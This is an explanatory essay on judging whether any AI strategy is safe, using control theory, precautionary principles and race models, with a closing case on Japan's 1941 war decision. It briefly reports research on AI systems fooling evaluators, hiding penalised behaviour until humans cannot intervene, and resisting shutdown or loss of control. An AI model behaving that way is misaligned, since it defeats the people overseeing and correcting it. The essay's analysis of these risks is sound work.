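# How to tell when every AI strategy carries a serious risk of catastrophe

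## What it means to have no safe option

A decision-maker has no safe option when every choice, including doing nothing, carries a serious risk of disaster. Governments have believed they were in this position before, usually over war or weapons. Some forecasters and strategists now say the same about advanced artificial intelligence, arguing that racing to build it, slowing down alone, sabotaging rivals and stopping by treaty could each end in catastrophe. For AI, catastrophe here means the death of a large share of humanity or a permanent loss of people's power over their own future. For the historical decisions, it means whatever disaster the decision-makers feared.

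The fear centres on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Whether such a system would be dangerous depends largely on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers train a model rather than writing those aims into it line by line, and they cannot fully predict what behaviour the training will produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes two ways training can go wrong. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right without making the answers more accurate. A model may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the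 coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

That is harmless in a game, but the same fault is worrying in a system that can outplan the people supervising it and has reasons to resist shutdown. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it similarly, with "no clear path to regaining control", and includes people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. Not every such event would be a catastrophe. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts scenarios by how badly they hurt people and how hard they are to stop. Its scale runs from deviations that people can contain fairly easily, through a "bounded" loss of control that people could still contain at great cost, to a strict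 form that ends in extinction.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. The February report treats alignment as an open scientific problem, but judges that the AI systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control and that the evidence could not settle whether later ones would. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes how, by September, a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers had pushed self-improving AI into the centre of public debate. Yet *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, still finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, while recommending continued monitoring. That finding counts against confident predictions of doom. It counts less against the claim that no option is safe, because "weak plausibility" might include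 a one-in-fifty chance that everyone dies, which most people would not accept.

### Why stopping can be dangerous too

The obvious response is not to build a dangerous AI, but somebody else might build it. In a unilateral pause, one developer or country stops while its rivals remain free to continue. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recently took a small step in that direction. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company postponed pre-training its next model, the first large stage of building one, until at least January because of safety and security concerns. A delay like this reduces a developer's lead over its nearest rival. Little is lost if the rival is just as careful, but if the rival is reckless, the pause may leave the most dangerous part of the work to the developer least suited to do it.

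Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not favour going as far as stopping AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI brings great benefits, and he believes safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

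A verified agreement to slow or stop AI development, in which each side can check that the other complies, addresses the worry about rivals. But the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would probably end the surge of investment driving AI progress, and that the surge would be difficult to restart. On this view, never developing superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk to humanity's existence. This is an argument for accepting more risk. It does not make a long pause a catastrophe in the sense used here, because people who choose to stop keep their power over the future unless the pause becomes impossible to undo.

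Strategists who see danger in every option sometimes argue that any plan with a significant risk of human extinction is bad, and that no feasible plan avoids such a risk. They conclude that every feasible plan is bad and the task is to pick the least bad one, a phrase that also appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario with several competing plans. The reasoning holds if someone can rank the bad plans, but there are several rival rules for doing so. Few people apart from writers like wolajacy would dispute the first premise. The argument depends mainly on the second, in which "significant" and "feasible" are open to interpretation.

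### The minefield

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, compared AI development to a race across a minefield in *Racing through a minefield* (2022). Each player hopes to finish ahead, but anyone who moves too fast may set off a mine big enough to endanger all of them. A careless player may overtake a cautious one who slows down to look at the ground. Cautious developers therefore have to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower theirs, but slowly enough that they don't cause the disaster themselves.

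The dangers are also hard to detect. Penalising a system for bad behaviour may remove the behaviour, or may teach the system to hide it until humans can no longer intervene. Nor is it enough for one developer to be careful. Even if making a powerful system safe took only about 10% more effort than making a dangerous one, Karnofsky thought the outlook would be nerve-racking, because so many developers might skip the extra work.

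Karnofsky's picture resembles what people usually mean by a race, in which rivals become less cautious because each fears the other will get there first. But in an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he rejected the common view that everyone in AI wishes to slow down and feels forced to race. A verified agreement can free rivals to slow down if they are racing out of fear, but it has much less to offer a rival who wants to race anyway. Karnofsky also put roughly even odds on things going well even if humanity stays reckless, while insisting that it is taking far more risk than it should.

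Also in 2022, Karnofsky split the dilemma into two risks. He imagined a company that could build transformative AI within a year and had six months to two years before anyone else was likely to field a comparable system. Action risk is the chance of catastrophe from what an actor does. If the company goes ahead, it may unwittingly train systems that pursue goals nobody intended and take power when they find a way to. Inaction risk is the chance of catastrophe from others or from events if the actor holds back. In this case, a less careful developer may build the same thing.

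Action risk and inaction risk affect each other. A company that built a powerful and safe system could use it to strengthen defences, speed up alignment research and share the results with competitors, or help governments enforce an agreement. Each of these would lower the danger from others, so accepting some action risk today might reduce inaction risk later. Karnofsky saw that this reasoning is tempting, because a company will easily persuade itself that its systems are safer than its rivals' and that it should go first. Inaction risk is probably harder to estimate, since it depends on other people's plans, and a high estimate suits anyone who already wants to proceed.

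### When the crash is already certain

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, has an exact version of the trapped decision-maker. It starts with a set of failure states, which the system must never enter, and a set of controllers, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. The viability kernel is the set of situations from which at least one course of action still avoids disaster. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, write it in symbols that come to this:

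X_V = { x : some controller u exists such that the path from x under u never enters the failure set }

Every path that starts outside the kernel ends in failure within a finite time, whatever the controller does. Some of these starting states look perfectly healthy, even though nothing can now prevent failure.

For example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a wall that blocks the whole road, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, which here is 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. At 45 metres from the wall, the driver can still stop. At 35 metres, a quarter of a second after passing the 40-metre point, a crash is certain, though the car has hit nothing and the passengers may have noticed nothing.

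From 35 metres, a car under full braking reaches the wall after about 2.6 seconds, but it needs 4 seconds to stop. A state with no safe option begins when a remedy needs more time than is left, counted with the remedy already under way. That moment may come well before any harm is visible. The driver's choice still matters, because the least bad option can be much better than the others. A car that brakes hard from 35 metres hits the wall at about 7 metres per second, with an eighth of the energy it would have had at full speed.

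LaValle (2020) explains in *The region of inevitable collision* that the distance needed to stop grows with the square of the speed, so the same car at 40 metres per second would need 160 metres. He also describes a small aircraft that flies into a cave whose network of corridors is too tight to escape. The aircraft is doomed once inside, and also at any point outside from which it cannot avoid the entrance. Obstacles may move too, and the robotics paper *Inevitable collision states* includes their motion in its definition, which brings the idea closer to a contest with rivals.

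Policies take time to work, so governments can start too late to prevent a harm that is still years away. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues calculated the latest year in which governments could start acting and still have a 67% chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees in 2100. That year was 2035 if the share of renewable energy rose by 2% a year, and 2045 if it rose by 5% a year.

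Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three things a remedy would draw on: progress in developing new capabilities safely, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development when safety requires it. A developer could evaluate the risk accurately and still be unable to restrain development. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, holds that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. If both judgments are right, the United States acting alone would lose its lead before a slowdown could make the risk very small, however today's systems behave.

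The presence or absence of early danger signs can easily mislead. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control if a malfunction sets it off. There may be no visible harm in that state. But they think society could remain in it without losing control by using monitoring, limits and emergency plans. That would mean it still lies inside the kernel, just as a car moving slowly near a wall can still stop if its brakes are good.

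### Three claims that sound alike

"There is no safe option" can mean that none exists, that none is politically feasible, or that nobody has thought of one. People switch between these meanings, but each requires different evidence.

The claim that no safe option exists is the most demanding, because it covers every possible course of action. The car at 35 metres cannot avoid a crash only because the example rules out steering. LaValle points out that a robot moving in two dimensions can swerve around a small obstacle. Results from policy models also depend on which actions are allowed. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) calculates the viability kernel for a lake and the farms beside it, and shows starting points from which even the strictest control cannot keep the system within its limits. The result holds for one set of parameters, one set of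 limits and one range of permitted controls. The kernel may grow if the managers have another tool.

A safe option can exist but be politically out of reach, which is different from having no safe option. Lifland wants an early pause in AI research and development, followed by an international slowdown deal, and would resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race regardless. He doesn't claim that superintelligence can't be made safe. Martin's point that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely is also about what people will agree to. Political limits can change faster than physical ones, so claims about them need a date. The word "feasible" in the least-bad argument tends to blur the two, so that evidence that governments are unwilling to act can be mistaken for evidence that they are unable to.

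The weakest claim, and often the only one the evidence supports, is that nobody has thought of a safe option. Showing that five plans are bad doesn't show that every plan is bad. Even in robotics, where engineers know the equations of motion, LaValle reports no practical way to determine accurately whether failure is unavoidable from a given state. Caution can also make safe options look unsafe. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter for simulated robots that is trained to avoid both failures and any region where its model of the world is unreliable. At first the filter blocks some safe moves, but it relaxes as data come in. This approach is sensible for a robot, but a strategist who counts every poorly understood policy as unsafe will find no safe policies, and that result will mostly reflect the limits of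 his own knowledge.

### Who is choosing, and how much risk is too much

Whether a safe option exists also depends on who is choosing. A company can delay its own training run, a government can slow every company under its jurisdiction, and all governments together could in principle slow everyone. Larger groups have more options because a group can do anything its members could do separately, plus some things they could not. So if all governments together have no safe option, no single company has one either, but a company may well have no safe option even when governments acting together do.

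The remaining variable is the threshold, which is the risk of failure that the designer will tolerate. Eisele and colleagues write this risk as δ and call a state viable if some policy has a probability of at least 1 − δ of keeping the system out of failure over a stated period. An actor making decisions about AI therefore has no safe option when every course open to it carries a chance of catastrophe above a stated threshold.

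Whether a safe option exists depends on who is choosing and how much risk they accept. Suppose a company faces a 10% chance of catastrophe if it builds and 15% if it holds back, while all governments acting together could reduce the chance to 2%. If the highest acceptable risk is 5%, the governments have a safe option but the company doesn't. At 1%, neither has one. At 12%, the company can consider building safe. The same effect appears in a real climate calculation. When Aengenheyster and colleagues lowered the tolerated risk of missing the 2-degree target to 5%, the last year to act moved from 2035 to 2022. On those figures, two policymakers in 2026 could differ only in how much risk they accept, yet one would have nine years left to act and the other would be four years too late.

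A threshold of zero risk is useless because almost no human choice meets it, and a threshold chosen after seeing the estimates is not much better. Anyone who says that no option is safe should specify the actor, the level of risk and the period before reporting the answer.

### Four questions for every case

The same four questions can test whether Japan's leaders in 1941 or an AI company in 2026 really had no safe option.

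1. Which options did the decision-makers list? The ones they left out matter as much, since a missing option can turn a failure of imagination into an apparent trap.
2. Why did they think each option dangerous? The reasons should show whether the danger came from their own action or from what others would do if they held back, and whether an option was unsafe or only unpopular.
3. How did they compare the options? Some people estimate probabilities, some look only at the worst outcome, and some never put the alternatives side by side.
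4. What later showed whether the diagnosis was right? For the older decisions, archives and events supply part of the answer. For AI the outcome is still open, so the test has to rest on warning indicators: observations, fixed in advance, that should change the estimated danger of at least one option.

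## Ranking options when each may end in catastrophe

A decision-maker with no safe option still has to choose, and the most familiar advice about dangerous technology, the precautionary principle, is little help. The principle, which appears in many environmental declarations and treaties, holds that governments should guard against serious harm before there is scientific proof that it will occur. Read strictly, it forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe, which works only when at least one option carries no such risk.

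The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that the principle, read strictly, "leads in no direction at all". Both regulating and not regulating create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. He thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the dangers. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, notice whatever risk comes easily to mind, and forget that precautions have side effects. Someone who pictures an AI system escaping human control may conclude that precaution means stopping, while someone who pictures a dictatorship with superintelligence may conclude that it means hurrying, and the principle cannot settle their disagreement.

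The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* includes a formal version of the principle by the philosopher Martin Peterson. His rule excludes every option that has any chance of an outcome worse than some fixed level, and gives no way to choose among the rest. If every option may end in catastrophe, the rule excludes them all.

Sunstein's critics reply that he attacks a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most versions apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This is a good answer for asbestos. But when every option could cause severe harm, only the point about unequal dangers still helps, and using it requires comparing those dangers.

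### Narrowing the principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) kept the principle but restricted it to cases that meet three conditions, which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls. The decision-makers have no probabilities they can trust, they care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and they face outcomes they cannot accept. In those cases they should choose the option with the best worst case, a rule known as maximin. He thought climate change could qualify, because some of the possible damage was catastrophic while stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world output.

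AI fits these conditions badly. Many people care a great deal about its potential gains, including cures for diseases. Rawls's reasoning also assumes that the cautious choice guarantees an acceptable result, which is not true for a state with no safe option. In his 2014 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel objects more broadly that Gardiner's conditions describe easy decisions, in which many rival rules would give the same answer, so they give little guidance on what to do when the conditions fail.

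Steel's own version of the precautionary principle has three adjustable parts: how bad the harm is, how much evidence there is for it, and what precaution to take. He adds a consistency test, under which a version of the principle may not recommend a precaution that it would also forbid. Decision-makers should choose the least burdensome precaution that passes. They should set the safety target first, then use the least demanding standard of evidence that passes the test.

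Suppose the aim is to avoid human extinction. If a scientifically plausible mechanism counts as enough evidence, the precautionary principle forbids racing to superintelligence. It also forbids a treaty, because a state might plausibly cheat and build an unsafe system in secret. If experiments had shown the danger of racing while the danger of cheating remained a conjecture, a version of the principle that required experimental evidence would rule out racing but allow the treaty. If the evidence for both dangers were equally strong, any version that ruled out one course would also rule out the other, so the principle could justify neither. Steel accepts that the principle cannot justify some actions, and gives the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a possible example.

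This improves on a veto that rules out every option. But strong evidence of a danger doesn't mean the danger is large. Steel's test could favour a plan mainly because nobody has studied how it might fail, so a decision-maker also needs a way to compare how large the risks are.

### Three rules and an invented example

The figures below are invented. They give the chance of catastrophe for a country choosing among three policies without knowing whether alignment will be easy or hard.

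| Policy | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 10% | 80% |
| Slowing alone | 30% | 50% |
| Verified agreement | 20% | 30% |

At any threshold below 10%, this country has no safe option. It can still rank the policies by expected risk, which is the average of the two figures in each row, weighted by how likely each column is. If h is the chance that alignment is hard, the expected risks in percentage points are:

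Racing: 10 + 70h

Slowing alone: 30 + 20h

Verified agreement: 20 + 10h

Racing has a lower expected risk than the agreement only if 10 + 70h is less than 20 + 10h, so h must be below 1/6. Slowing alone is never the best option while an agreement is available, because it is riskier than the agreement in both columns. If no agreement is possible, racing has a lower expected risk than slowing alone as long as h is below 0.4.

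Feasibility can therefore matter as much as the difficulty of alignment. If two advisers both put h at 0.3, they will agree that the expected risk is 23% under an agreement, 31% for racing and 36% for slowing alone. But if only one of them thinks an agreement is possible, that adviser will recommend it while the other recommends racing.

A country can only seek an agreement, though, and the attempt may fail. If failure would leave the country slowing alone, trying is better than racing only when the chance of success is above 5/13 (about 38%). If the country could go back to racing with nothing lost, any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile. People who disagree about whether to negotiate may therefore be disagreeing about how far a country would fall behind during the talks.

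Maximin needs no estimate of h. Taken literally, it cannot rank these policies, because the worst outcome of each is the same catastrophe. It gives an answer only if the decision-maker compares the chances of catastrophe in the worse column, where the agreement is lowest at 30% and slowing alone is next at 50%. The rule's weakness is that it ignores how unlikely the worse column may be. If h were 1%, the expected risk would be 20.1% under the agreement and 10.7% under racing, but someone following maximin would still choose the agreement, accepting nearly twice the risk of racing.

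Less strict rules give worst cases extra weight without ignoring everything else. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, a 2023 article, allows for such rules. It distinguishes two reasons for attending to bad scenarios: a dislike of unknown probabilities, and a view that worse scenarios deserve extra attention even when the probabilities are known. It defends the second. Someone who put h at 0.1 but gave the hard case double weight would prefer the agreement, with a weighted risk of 22% against 24% for racing, although racing has the lower expected risk.

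Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a policy's risk of catastrophe exceeds that of the best available policy. If alignment proves easy, racing is best, with a 10% risk, so the regret is 10 points for the agreement and 20 for slowing alone. If alignment proves hard, the agreement is best, with a 30% risk, so the regret is 50 points for racing and 20 for slowing alone. The agreement is therefore the choice, since its largest regret is only 10 points. Without an agreement, slowing alone is the best policy if alignment proves hard, which reduces racing's largest regret to 30 points. Slowing alone still has a largest regret of 20, so it becomes the choice.

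Maximin and minimax regret have agreed so far, but one change to the table separates them. Suppose slowing alone carried a 45% risk, instead of 30%, when alignment is easy. With no agreement available, maximin still favours slowing alone, but minimax regret now favours racing, whose largest regret is 30 points against 35 for slowing alone. If the agreement is added back as an option, racing's largest regret returns to 50 points and it ranks below slowing alone again. Including an agreement that nobody can obtain would therefore reverse the order of the other two options, so anyone using minimax regret should settle which options are feasible before calculating anything.

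Philosophers and economists disagree about which rule counts as precautionary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits, while Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst. For AI, expected risk seems the best place to start, if the decision-maker tries a range of values for h. In the original table, racing looks better for a country that could get an agreement only if it is more than five-sixths sure that alignment is easy. Debating whether a country can be that sure is more useful than debating which rule is more cautious.

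### Risks that build up during a delay

A single percentage for each policy hides when the danger arises. Switching on a new kind of system may carry a one-off risk, while waiting may carry a smaller risk every year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls these step risk and state risk. If the yearly risk is r and stays constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A yearly risk of 1% comes to 9.6% over ten years and 39.5% over fifty.

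Suppose, again with invented numbers, that building superintelligence today has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that ten years of safety research would cut this to 15%. If waiting carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk of waiting and then building is 23%, so waiting is safer. At 2% a year the total is 30.5%, slightly worse than building at once. The break-even point is about 1.9% a year. The decision-maker should stop waiting roughly when another year of research would remove less risk than the year adds.

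The yearly risk may change over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers train powerful systems without giant data centres. A delay that depends on threatening or monitoring those data centres would then become increasingly dangerous. Building first does not stop the risk from accumulating either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that catastrophes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field, could happen long after somebody builds it. A later system might misbehave even if the first did not, or a malicious group might gain control of a system that had been safe for years.

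Waiting is also valuable because people may learn something. If the country that puts h at 0.3 has to choose now, its best option is the agreement, which carries a 23% risk. If it could first find out whether alignment is easy or hard, it would race in the easy case and sign the agreement in the hard one, for an expected risk of 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%. If waiting added a 1% risk each year, it would be worth waiting up to eight years to find out.

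That calculation assumes that both policies will still be available when the answer is known. If the country's lead disappears while it waits, or its rival loses interest in a treaty, the information may come too late to change anything. An agreement usually keeps more choices open than a race, since a country can leave a treaty but may be unable to undo the creation of a superintelligence. But if wolajacy is right that AI investment would be hard to restart, even a temporary pause could close off some choices.

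### When the danger depends on a rival

The invented table gives slowing alone a fixed risk, but in practice the risk depends on what the rival does, and the rival may also be deciding whether to slow. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, to show that certain conditions must hold for each state to gain by racing whatever the other does. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often argue that states are in this position.

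The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each decides once whether to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution and moves more slowly, but it may still reach superintelligence first. There is no catastrophe if the winner paused, but if it raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer.

A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and catastrophe is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. When W is 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so a C of 5 means that catastrophe is five times as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it.

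The frontrunner's chance of winning when both states follow the same policy is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With no lead, P is one half. With a large lead and little uncertainty, P is close to 1. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B is the risk it accepts divided by σ. If it accepts a risk of 0.15 and σ is 0.1, B is 1.5 and racing multiplies the odds by about 4.5. Between evenly matched states, that raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

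Comparing the average payoffs of racing and pausing gives two thresholds for each state. In these formulas, L is the state's chance of losing when both states follow the same policy, which is 1 − P for the frontrunner and P for the laggard.

Pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

Pause even if the rival races: C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

The second threshold is much higher for evenly matched states, because a state that pauses while its rival races gives up most of its chance of winning and removes little of the danger. The table below applies the formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

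| State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, no lead | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 | Any C | C above 1.4 |
| Laggard facing that lead | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds" according to which pairs of choices are stable, meaning that neither state would gain by changing its own choice alone. For evenly matched states, the world is Preemption when C is below 1.6, and each state races whatever the other does. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the world is Trust, and each state prefers to pause if the other will and to race if the other won't. When C is above 8.9, the world is Safe Harmony, and each state pauses whatever the other does.

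The fourth world, Subversion, arises when one state has a lead. With a lead of 0.2 and C between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses because it expects to win anyway and fears a catastrophe. The laggard races because the frontrunner's caution gives it a chance to catch up. When C is above 3.6, the laggard pauses too, since it can count on the frontrunner to do so. The most dangerous project may therefore be the one in second place, because a lead makes restraint easier for the state that holds it but harder for the state behind.

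A smaller prize makes pausing more attractive. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for evenly matched states drop from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because corner-cutting then gives a less reliable advantage. With σ at 0.2 and W at 1, the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2.

In the Trust world, each state has to judge how likely its rival is to pause. The more a state fears catastrophe, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will pause. For evenly matched states with C at 2, pausing is the better choice only if the chance that the rival pauses is above 79%. With C at 5, a chance above 20% is enough.

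The model also implies that one state can do little alone to reduce the risk. If two evenly matched states both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, it falls only to 12.3%, because the other state will probably win and may then lose control. If both pause, it falls to zero. At a threshold of 5%, a state whose rival is certain to race therefore has no safe option, even though pausing together would be safe. In this model, a state races only because it also fears defeat, and would always pause if it cared only about avoiding catastrophe.

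### Where the 15% comes from

Everything in the model depends on the 15% risk, and the evidence for that number is weak. In a footnote, Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of about 5% for human extinction. They also cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51.4% gave outcomes this severe at least a 10% chance, and an older survey that put the risk of "bad or extremely bad" outcomes at 31%. They then call 15% an evidence-based estimate. They give no calculation connecting the surveys to that figure, and they don't present any of the surveyed numbers as the risk of a race in particular, so it would be safer to treat 15% as an assumption.

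The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe from racing. If racing carried a 5% risk but gave the same advantage in speed, evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest would pause together only if C were above 6.8, and pause alone only if C were above 32.

The model, however, assumes that a state accepting more risk also moves faster, which can produce odd results. If the risk of racing doubles to 30%, the threshold for pausing alone rises from 8.9 to 21.3, because the paused state also falls further behind. If people instead learned that racing at the same speed was twice as dangerous as they had thought, the threshold would fall to 3.1. The second calculation seems more relevant, because evidence about AI risk usually concerns the danger of systems that developers already plan to build at a given pace.

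Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people see loss of control as increasingly costly. They cite open letters and opinion polls from 2023, the Biden administration's executive order on AI that October, and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed the following month. This evidence is weaker than it looks. People who worry more about extinction may simply think it is more likely, which would change the 15% in the model, not C. The pollsters didn't ask whether people would prefer defeat by a rival. Governments can also change their policies, as the United States did when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

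### Testing the model against the case for restraint

*Against racing to AGI* covers much of the same ground without equations and shows which of the model's assumptions matter most. Leonard Dung co-wrote both works, so they are not independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the view that a state should race because whoever controls AGI first could dominate everyone else. They grant for the sake of argument that AGI may come soon and that national security depends on who gets it, but they still think racing is a mistake.

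First, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner takes all. A state may need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, perhaps many generations of AI rather than one. Rivals can steal the leader's models, and AI companies' security is generally thought to be far too weak to stop a determined state. A rival facing defeat could also sabotage or bomb a data centre. If these points are right, W is below 1 and pausing becomes easier to justify. The obvious objection is that AI systems that speed up AI research could turn a small lead into an enormous one. They answer that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that lost control of its AI would not dominate its rivals. This is a reason to fear the race, but a winner that kept control might still take everything.

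The model also leaves out every danger they name except takeover by misaligned AI. The others are misuse of AI that obeys its owners, preventive war by a state afraid of losing, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. They add that faster and better-armed military AI could make nuclear war more likely. A preventive war could happen before either side wins, and several of the other dangers would remain even if alignment succeeded. Yet in the model, a winner who paused is perfectly safe.

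That simplification favours the moratorium. If a winner who paused still had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the rest of the model stayed the same, the threshold for evenly matched states to pause alongside a pausing rival would rise from 1.6 to 2.7. Mutual restraint could still be the best choice, but it would no longer count as safe under a risk threshold below 5%. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the contest ends when one state builds superintelligence. They acknowledge that the loser might still build its own, which would add another risk of catastrophe however careful the winner had been.

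The largest difference is over whether a state can influence its rival. In the model each state chooses once, so neither can respond to the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing makes a rival more likely to race, partly by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. They argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment, the movement of researchers between countries and the release of many leading models for anyone to download. Their argument depends partly on that judgement, which could become outdated. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they regard that certainty as unrealistic. The model does cover that case, which is the hardest for anyone who thinks no option is safe. In it, evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest should pause alone only if C is above 8.9.

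Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out their reasoning in a series of payoff tables. At first each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. They then cut the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the extra dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because victory may not bring domination. A state whose rival holds back now does equally well either way. Holding back becomes the better reply to a rival that holds back only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation. They intend the numbers to show only the order of the outcomes. The case for restraint depends heavily on the last change, and they do not estimate how likely such cooperation is.

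They do suggest ways to get it, including verification and penalties for cheating. In the model, for evenly matched states with C at 1, racing against a pausing rival is worth about 0.07 more than pausing, so a penalty larger than about 7% of the value of victory would remove the incentive to race. When victory means supremacy over every other country, that may be far more than ordinary economic sanctions could impose.

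States could also threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but are unsure whether it would reduce the overall danger. Each side would have to believe the threat and agree roughly on what would trigger it. If cyberattacks stopped working against well-defended projects, the only threat left might be a missile strike, which could start another catastrophe and might hit a data centre that the attacker had wrongly identified.

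## Japan's decision for war in 1941

In December 1941 Japan attacked American and British territory while its army was still fighting in China. Few of the leaders who chose war expected to defeat the United States. They chose it because they had come to believe that peace would also ruin Japan, though more slowly.

### How Japan lost its oil

Japan had been at war in China since July 1937 and relied on foreign suppliers to keep fighting. *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States* (Kobayashi Tomonori, 2025) reports that in 1936 almost 86% of Japan's imports came from outside the economic bloc it was trying to form with Manchuria and China. Most of Japan's oil came from the United States.

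In July 1941 Japan sent troops into southern French Indochina, in what is now Vietnam. Moriyama explains in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941* that the Japanese army and navy had concluded from intelligence, including decoded telegrams, that they could avoid a showdown if they left British territory and the Dutch East Indies alone. They were wrong, and at the end of the month the United States froze Japanese assets and began to require licences for oil exports. American officials issued licences but gave Japan no way to pay, so the oil stopped.

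Days later Admiral Nagano Osami, chief of the Naval General Staff, put the case for war to the Emperor. When the Emperor asked about a long war, Nagano replied that he could not count on winning, although his own papers predicted victory. Saito (2014), in *The Conflict of Realism and Liberalism*, quotes a navy diary according to which the Emperor seemed to doubt whether it was wise to start a war with no prospect of success. Saito adds that the Americans were also too optimistic, because they expected harsh sanctions to deter Japan.

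### The conferences

Japan's prime minister could not set policy alone. The cabinet and the military staffs advised the Emperor separately, and a single dissenting minister could force the cabinet to resign. Ministers and staff chiefs met in liaison conferences to find wording that everyone could accept, then took the most serious decisions to an Imperial Conference in the Emperor's presence. Nobutaka Ike translated the records of these meetings in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967).

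The Imperial Conference of 6 September resolved that Japan would "forthwith decide upon war against America" if, by early October, diplomacy offered no prospect of meeting Japan's demands (University of Virginia Law Library, *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941 (Tentative Translation)*). The decision presented those demands as the minimum Japan needed for self-preservation.

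When the Emperor questioned him in early September, Nagano conceded that Japan could not defeat the United States militarily. He compared Japan to a dying patient whose doctor proposes a drastic operation. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), a history blog post, puts the operation's chance of success at 30%, and adds that Nagano saw no chance if Japan waited until the end of 1942. The post gives no calculation behind the 30%, so it is best read as a figure of speech. The comparison also assumes, without proof, that Japan was doomed unless it went to war. A patient who will certainly die without surgery should accept poor odds, but Japan could have left China instead.

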